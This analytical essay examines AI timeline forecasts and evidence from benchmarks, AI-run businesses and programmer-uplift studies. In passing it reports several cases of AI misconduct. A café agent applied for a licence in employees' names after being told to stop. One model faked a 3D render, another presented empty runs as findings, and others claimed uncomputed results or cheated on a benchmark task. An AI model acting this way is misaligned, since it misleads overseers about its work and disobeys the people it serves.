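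Forecasters who expect AI to master tasks in the order humans find them difficult can be wrong in both directions. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But someone who concludes from the proof that AI must immediately master tasks humans find easier is relying on the same faulty ranking. Models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, as Understanding AI points out.

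### What a calculator leaves unsolved

A few lines of code can add 1,000-digit numbers exactly, so if an AI can run code, its inability to do such sums unaided is a poor reason to forecast a later date for human-level AI. Employers accept that accountants use spreadsheets. An Automated Coder would run programs as part of its work, so poor mental arithmetic would barely delay that milestone. Legg's test for Minimal AGI compares AI with people, and it would be odd to let only the people use calculators.

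Someone who shares Marcus's view could answer that the calculator removes the arithmetic errors but not their cause. A system that adds by rules of thumb might also apply a tax rule or a contract clause that way, and no calculator can check those. The worry is fair, but evidence about arithmetic can't settle a prediction about tax and contracts.

A calculator also doesn't help a system that fails to use it when needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when Anthropic's researchers could find no sign of the calculation inside the network. Mohsenvand found that Qwen3.5-0.8B requested exact arithmetic in 81% of the cases that needed it, and training raised this to 99%. A developer can also avoid the problem by having the harness send every calculation to a program. This failure resembles a confident false answer to a factual question and looks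 about as fixable.

The system must then set up the right calculation. After its training, Mohsenvand's model still set up about 7% of word problems incorrectly. On a standard set of school problems, it used exact arithmetic for 619 and solved 53% of them, while the original model had solved 59% of the same problems unaided. The training had harmed its reasoning more than the exact arithmetic helped. Exact arithmetic doesn't correct a misunderstood question, though larger models may not lose reasoning ability in the same way.

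Losing track of a known procedure is the failure that matters most for dating human-level AI. Code prevents this in the Tower of Hanoi and long sums because a programmer, human or AI, can write down every step in advance. Nobody can do so when reconciling a year of messy accounts, because each entry needs interpretation and an early misreading affects everything after it. A harness can store the running totals, but the model still has to keep track of why it treated a similar payment differently in March. The failures on long sums suggest that in work like this, a model may do every step well and still lose its place, without any sign in the finished answer.

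That warning affects forecasts of unsupervised office work much more than forecasts of Automated Coder, whose programs can be tested as they grow. The weakness behind it also makes AI less reliable on long tasks in general, so a forecaster who has already allowed for the gap between 50% and 99% success should not add more years for arithmetic.

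## Whether benchmark success carries over to real work

Few benchmarks resemble everyday work such as reconciling a year of messy accounts, so forecasters who accept the same scores can disagree by years about when AI will be able to do whole jobs. Some treat a benchmark as a fair sample of what AI can do at work. Others suspect that turning a task into a test question removes much of what makes a job hard. Several groups have tried to find out who is right by making their tests more like work, and one has put AI in charge of a real shop and a real café.

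### Tasks and projects with a clear brief

OpenAI released GDPval, a set of computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience designed the tasks. Graders compare each AI answer with a human one. At first the best models outperformed the humans about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, according to Wiblin.

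People graded the original answers, but AI models graded the later ones, and a human panel might have been less impressed. Wiblin is still confident the improvement is real, because less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human answers. His more serious objection is that someone has already decided what needs doing in each task, and deciding that is often the hard part of a job. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

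The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced it because they doubted that rising scores on research benchmarks showed how much paid work AI could do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from professionals on the freelance site Upwork, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. One asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

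The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a 15.8% success rate for Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This appears to be the freelance test that Christiano cited as a sign that AI's gains were spreading beyond checkable work.

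Part of the rise up to July came from giving the models more resources. By July the budget per project had gone from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each model could use more than 30 professional applications. The Center had also added a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. An employer could use the same setup, so the later scores are a fair measure of what AI can do, but the trend overstates how much the models themselves improved.

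Anthropic's table also doesn't show whether people or an AI judged Fable 5.2's work, which matters because an AI judge may be more lenient. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. If an equally lenient judge produced Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the true score would be 14% to 18%. But that judge would also have inflated Fable 5.1's score, and the true figure for that model would be 6% to 8%, at most half of what human evaluators gave the older Fable 5. That is hard to believe, so the 41.3% is probably about right. Chance could move a score based on 240 projects by about six points in either direction, much less than the 23-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

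One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the automated judge went wrong. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not made from it. A reviewer has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry to notice this. Current AI is bad at using such software, so an AI reviewer tends to miss the same things as the AI worker.

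A forecast that AI will soon manage month-long software projects doesn't imply that it will manage month-long projects in general. On METR's software tasks, AI succeeds less often as the time a person would need increases, but on the RLI its success rate stays flat or rises slightly. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR also found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

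### Work scattered across files and colleagues

Freelancers on the RLI get a brief and all the necessary files, whereas employees often have to work out which files matter. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that would take people weeks, with material consisting of thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. When the test came out in June, Fable 5 scored highest but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources, an error that a busy manager could easily overlook.

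By November, Fable 5.2 met 66% of the individual requirements in a revised version of the test, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1. That is a much smaller gain than the same two models showed on the RLI.

Epoch AI tried to hand over its own work to AI models, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but a colleague would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

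The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do, a conclusion that would be worthless even if the arithmetic were correct.

One task, making basic charts, had already dropped out of the test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect automation to spread task by task, as AI reaches the human standard on each. Until then, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes of an AI that scores 65%.

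Newer models still fall short at real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

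### Running a business

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and trying to make as much money as it can. According to Wiblin, models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

The simulation is an imperfect guide to business sense. The best strategy is to persuade suppliers to sell their stock for almost nothing and then sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models scored lower because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, which rules out the most ruthless tactics. But the main weakness Wiblin describes, that the models don't analyse how to maximize their profit, would matter in any business.

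Andon Labs has moved from simulation to real businesses, putting AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The agents hire staff, order supplies, attract customers and apply for permits. Both businesses function. Mona, the café's agent, found electricity and broadband suppliers, hired two baristas and manages them through Slack.

It also makes mistakes that a competent manager would rarely make. It sometimes misses the deadline for the day's order, which leaves the café with no coffee or food to sell. It bought 120 eggs although the café cannot cook them, and replaced fresh tomatoes with tinned ones in the sandwiches because the fresh ones kept going off. It submitted an invented floor plan for an outdoor seating permit. It also applied for an alcohol licence in the name of an Andon Labs employee, and tried again with another employee's name after being caught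 and told to stop.

In two months, the café sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. The shop's agent, Luna, handled daily operations fairly well, but it ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale.

The losses don't show how much the errors cost, because most of the shop's money went on rent and many cafés run by people also fail within a few years. A fair comparison would need a human manager with the same premises and starting budget. The list of errors is more informative than the balance sheet, because it includes ordinary lapses as well as poor strategy. Wiblin thinks the larger problem at the shop is that Luna gives almost no thought to long-term plans.

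### People working with AI

Benchmarks and experimental cafés both test AI working more or less alone. Productivity trials measure how much faster people work with AI's help, and some forecasting models use this figure as an input. METR ran randomized trials with experienced open-source programmers and found in 2025 that AI slowed them down, while coding benchmark scores were rising quickly.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed programmers up materially, but METR no longer trusts the trial to measure the size of the speedup. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work.

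Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks. AI would cut five of them to 20 minutes each and make no difference to the rest, saving a third of the total time. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the other six take 320 minutes with AI instead of 360, so the measured saving is only 11%. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed. Many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is a poor measure of how much they get done. Their own estimates are unreliable too, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

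The 2025 slowdown is easier to reconcile with high benchmark scores because METR's human times came from testers who were new to each codebase. Wiblin suggests that someone who works with the software every day might sometimes need only a tenth as long. Measured against such a person, a ten-hour horizon would be a one-hour horizon. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI would take about 14 months to make up that tenfold difference.

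Faster programming also speeds up a whole project, but by a smaller factor. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. METR estimated that the company's research had sped up by only about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The two figures are compatible, because more code is not necessarily more useful code and programming is only part of a project. If programming takes up half of a project and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

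As models improve, the time people spend supervising them falls more slowly than the number of interventions they need. METR points out that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer.

### Why feedback matters

AI is strongest at programming and mathematics largely because of how companies train it. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Wiblin reports that METR and others think the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest is how much feedback a task provides. A coding agent can learn within seconds whether its program passes a test, whereas the effect of tinned tomatoes on a café's takings may take weeks to appear, and even then nobody can be sure the tomatoes caused it.

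METR notes that companies can train AI on any task a computer can score. A benchmark made of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate how well AI does ordinary work, unless its designers can make it more realistic than the companies' own training exercises.

The RLI is less exposed to this problem because human evaluation is slow and expensive. A company could train a model on similar projects with an AI judge, but if that judge missed fakes as often as the Center's, the training would also reward fake bathroom pictures.

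### Whether the gap is closing

In July, Wiblin said that on messy tasks AI had gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". He also said no test could show whether AI was improving faster on messy work or clean work, meaning tasks with clear goals and quick, reliable feedback. The two kinds of work have no common unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at one and 10% better at the other.

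The odds of success are a rough common unit. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 80% to 89%. The table applies this measure to the scores Anthropic published for two successive models.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 2.3 |
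| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (share of requirements met) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2 |

On these figures, AI improved faster at freelance projects than at programming, and more slowly at finding its way through a company's files. Neither comparison is as clear as it looks. A client accepts or rejects a whole project, so a modest improvement in each part can have a large effect on the result. If a project has 20 independent requirements and an AI meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all of them 12% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 36%. This improvement doubles the odds of meeting a single requirement, as happened on the programming tests, but quadruples the odds of an acceptable project.

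AA-Briefcase has the opposite bias because it gives credit for partial success. Artificial Analysis also rates the models by comparing their work directly, and Fable 5.2 gained 116 points over Fable 5.1 on that rating. Under the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about two in three comparisons with Fable 5.1. By that measure, its progress looks similar to its progress in programming.

The November results therefore weaken the case that AI's progress on messy work is falling further behind its progress on benchmarks, but they do not establish that it is catching up. They also count against one version of the sceptical argument, that training on checkable problems produces little improvement elsewhere. No program can reliably judge an animated advertisement, yet AI became much better at producing work that a client would accept. Companies may have trained their models on similar projects,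 but that would also show that they can make progress without a perfect automatic check.

But freelance projects are messy only in that they lack an automatic check. Their goals are fairly clear, and the work ends on delivery. The RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client or whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It can't show whether AI is getting better at deciding what to do without a brief. The evidence on that is thinner and less encouraging. Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard, and Wiblin's figures for the shop and the café end in July.

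Forecasters have good reason to expect AI to handle most self-contained remote projects sooner than they expected a year ago. They have less reason to move up their dates for a manager's job, and AI research falls somewhere in between. Anthropic tested its Mythos model on past decisions about the direction of research, with AI judging the results. Mythos suggested something better 64% of the time when staff thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to improve on the good decisions, without anyone knowing beforehand which ones were good.

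## Forecasting models that add the gaps to the trend

An AI that tops a benchmark may still be months or years from doing the job the benchmark imitates. To forecast when AI will be able to do the job, the AI Futures Project in 2025 listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. By August 2026 its forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, a figure that already reflects the time people spend checking and fixing the AI's work.

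### From a saturated benchmark to a working coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate when a "superhuman coder" might be developed. This AI could do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does. The company could also use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

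One of their two methods, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research tasks, such as making a training program run faster. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they thought was about the level of the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 during 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges around that date. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that saturation would come between September 2025 and January 2031.

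The record scores came from letting an AI make several attempts and keeping the best one. An AI could therefore saturate RE-Bench while producing many poor attempts, much as agent B in the earlier example scores well on pass@5. Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI at this level to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They dropped two of the benchmark's seven tasks, one because a lucky guess could score well and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

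They next listed seven gaps between a saturated RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. Each milestone adds a requirement to all the earlier ones, so a gap is the extra time an AI needs to reach a milestone after reaching the one before it. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | What the AI must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
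|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | A vague description of the goal and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AGI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
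| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

FutureSearch's forecasters expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than the others did, but their total is larger, mainly because they thought AI would take much longer to cope with large codebases, missing feedback and unforeseen problems. The three forecasts therefore disagree more about when AI will handle messy tasks than about task length.

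The sums of the median gaps are not the forecasters' medians for the whole distance. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months. Each has a median of 6 months, so the medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months, so the median total is 37. It is higher than 12 because one long gap makes the total long, however short the other gap is.

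If the two gaps always had the same length, the possible totals would be 2, 12 and 72, and the median would be 12. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were correlated but not identical, which puts their median totals above the sums in the table. Their ranges were very lopsided. Lifland gave the feedback gap an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6 months but, under the type of distribution they used, an average of about 21.

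### Where reliability enters

Benchmarks-and-gaps does not list reliability as a separate gap. The time-horizon milestone requires 80% success, and the AI has to keep meeting that requirement as the projects become larger and vaguer. The feedback gap covers another part of the problem, and the forecasters estimated its length partly from how far RE-Bench scores fell when an AI could no longer make several attempts and keep the best.

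Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the forecast's date back by about nine months. The forecast assumes that horizons double every four and a half months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon, or two doublings. Requiring 99% would add another 20 months if agents fail at a constant rate, or almost three years on METR's curve with the tenfold gap.

These additions assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would instead get steadily faster, each taking 10% less time than the one before, even without allowing for AI's help with research. He argued that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than the step from one day to two. On this path, much of the extra reliability would add little time. In the forecast's other method, which simply extends METR's trend, Lifland's median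 requirement was an 80% horizon of ten years. By the time AI reached it, doublings would take less than a month, and going from 80% to 99% reliability would take about three months, compared with 20 at a constant rate.

### Speed-ups and a coding error

The months in the table assume AI progress at its 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up research as it improved, so they divided each stretch of progress by a multiplier that grows along the way. In an example they give, the multiplier is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If *f* is the fraction of the distance covered, they meant to calculate:

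multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × 75^*f*

Here 0.1 is the extra speed at the start, and 75 is the ratio of the final extra speed (7.5) to the initial one. Halfway along, research goes 1.87 times as fast as it would without AI. But their code did not subtract 1 and add it back, so it calculated 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^*f*, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point.

With these example figures, the intended formula shortens Lifland's 42.5 months to about 22, and the faulty one shortens them to about 16. In the full simulation, the error made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025.

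Even when calculated with the correct formula, AI help with research roughly halves the forecast wait. That help has to come from AIs that have not yet crossed all the gaps, so the date depends heavily on how much a still unreliable agent can contribute. The forecasters' first estimate of that contribution was probably too high. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the method it replaced, in large part because it used lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding.

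### Objections to the 2025 forecast

The blogger titotal wrote a long critique of the forecast in 2025, much of it about accelerating doublings of the time horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months (4.5/0.1). Starting from March 2025, the time horizon would become infinite at the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon required for a superhuman coder.

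The assumption about whether doublings accelerate matters most when the required horizon is long. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes to Lifland's ten working years takes about 16 doublings. These would take about six years at a constant pace, until early 2031, or about three years if the pace accelerates, until early 2028. Several forms of growth fitted the few data points available in 2025, so the choice between 2028 and 2031 rested on judgement. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, though the two still disagreed about method.

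From the start, the forecast published FutureSearch's dissenting numbers beside the others. FutureSearch's benchmarks-and-gaps median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After considering factors outside the models, the three gave 2033, 2030 and 2028 respectively. Lifland set his own date later than his model's in case the model was missing something. He wrote in August 2026 that his 2030 date now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028.

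In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable. The table of gaps is best read as a record of what three groups of people believed. It shows where they disagreed, for example that FutureSearch's later date comes from the feedback and complexity gaps. But it gives someone who doubts the estimates little reason to accept the total.

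### Why the forecasters turned to uplift

The AI Futures Model at first used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an AI must be to qualify as an Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two serious weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the forecast dates vary widely depending on the answer.

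The group's spring forecast showed both problems. When Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, he removed 1.6 doublings. The AI Futures Project reported that he had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and at that pace 1.6 doublings take about six months. The type of task matters even more. Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. That difference equals 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at Kokotajlo's pace.

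Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, avoids much of this trouble. An uplift of 2 means that engineers finish their work in half the time. Lifland and colleagues are much less uncertain about the uplift that corresponds to an AC than about the time horizon that does. They also expect faster-than-exponential growth to matter less for uplift.

Uplift takes account of reliability because failures cost engineers time. Suppose that instructing an agent and checking its work takes a share *c* of the time a task would take by hand, and that an engineer has to redo a share *r* of tasks from scratch. The uplift is then:

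uplift = 1 / (*c* + *r*)

If *c* is 30% and *r* is 20%, the uplift is 2. Halving the failures raises it to 2.5. An uplift of 20 requires *c* and *r* to total no more than 5%, or three minutes of human effort for each hour-long task. An agent that failed one task in ten could never reach 20 if people had to redo its failures, even if checking took no time. It could reach 20 if other agents found and repaired the mistakes. A forecast based on uplift therefore already accounts for ordinary failures, and a forecaster who added a separate allowance for them would count them twice.

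Measured uplift leaves out some failures. If nobody notices a bug until next year, the time not spent fixing it counts as time saved this year. Uplift also rises if engineers check an agent's work less carefully as they come to trust it, even though the agent has not improved.

### From twofold to twentyfold

The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that (uplift − 1), the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at regular intervals. The number of months until AC is:

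months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

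| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The forecast date depends fairly little on the uplift needed for AC, which is hard to observe in advance. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32 for this uplift, and using that value adds less than four months. The date depends more on present uplift, for which the evidence is poor. METR's trial, which probably understates the effect, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an April survey. Kokotajlo also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered all AI research work, not only coding.

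The doubling time comes mainly from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

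Employees probably exaggerate, but exaggerating by a constant factor need not distort the growth rate. If they always report twice the true extra speed, a rise from 1.125 to 2.5 times normal speed would be reported as a rise from 1.25 to 4, and the extra speed grows twelvefold either way. But if people exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, the true doubling time is longer than the surveys suggest.

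### What happens near full automation

The simple formula assumes a constant doubling time until AC. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AC approaches, because the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecaster chooses the shape of this curve. It can rise steeply, so that AI masters the remaining tasks almost together, or it can have a long tail, so that AI still fails some tasks long after it has mastered most of the others.

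The curve's ceiling is above 100%, so AI reaches full automation at some finite level of capability. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which Lifland and colleagues consider unrealistic. The full model can therefore represent failures that take a long time to disappear, but not a failure that no increase in capability would remove. Someone who agrees with Marcus or LeCun that today's methods lack an essential ability would reject the assumption that enough capability removes every failure, and no choice of the other settings would represent their view properly.

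Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo in publishing personal dates in August, raised a problem of this kind. He thought that progress towards AC might depend on how well AI judges evidence and how faithfully it follows its instructions. Weaknesses in these abilities have already held uplift down, so the trend includes their effect so far. But if these abilities improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill can't compensate for them, they will increasingly limit uplift and its growth will slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reliability would affect an uplift forecast in this way, and the past trend would not show the slowdown before it began.

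### Revenue and personal judgement

The August model's third way of setting the capability needed for AC uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, and use a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year.

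Revenue partly reflects reliability too, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for an agent whose mistakes cost more than it saves. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models. Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight because the level needed for AC is clearer for uplift than for revenue or time horizons, and because (uplift − 1) seems to grow more nearly exponentially with capability than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

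Kokotajlo got similar dates for AC from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which he found striking. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments, because one person chose all the inputs and already had a view about the date. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing beliefs, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift estimates.

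Each forecaster then adjusted the combined result. The table shows the dates by which they gave AC a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier than the model's. Halstead thought the model's forecast too confident and lowered the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen obstacles. Lifland moved his date later because the model might contain mistakes and because it assumes that training data will improve in step with AI methods. He thought this assumption might fail where companies can't rely fully on AI-generated training data.

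The medians span just over two years, while the 90% dates span four decades. A forecaster who worries about persistent failures can have a median not much later than Kokotajlo's but assign a larger chance to a very long wait, which a table of medians would not show.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* gives its authors another way to date AC. They measure how fast real events are progressing relative to the scenario and apply that pace to the remaining events. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out, so he had expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

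In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Treating each category of prediction as a unit gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

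AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The authors' largest quantitative error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. They judged that the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been accurate, but that China had not yet concentrated its AI companies' efforts, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

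A critic of the February grading pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65% average speed, while AI's uplift to research was, by the authors' own estimates, only 17% of what they had forecast. The authors explain that part of this shortfall came from lowering their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began. One of them also replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Even so, early in 2026 AI appeared to be much closer to the forecast on tests than in its effect on research, a difference that matters for reliability and that Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

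Naam argues that a similar shortfall persisted into the autumn. The scenario's time horizons imply that AI should soon complete tasks that take people years, but OpenAI's agents still often failed research tasks that take people a few hours. His comparison also has a weakness, because OpenAI's internal tasks are a different mix from METR's.

### The November revision

The AI Futures forecasters now estimate that the research speed-up, which was behind the *AI 2027* scenario in February, was ahead of it by November. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. From that guess, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

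In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimates of early research speed-ups, which moved the dates in its gap-based forecast years later. METR's findings suggest that this correction may have gone too far, because AI had greatly accelerated research before it could work alone.

The forecasters responded by using several methods to estimate when a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), would arrive. Some of these methods rely on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

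| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

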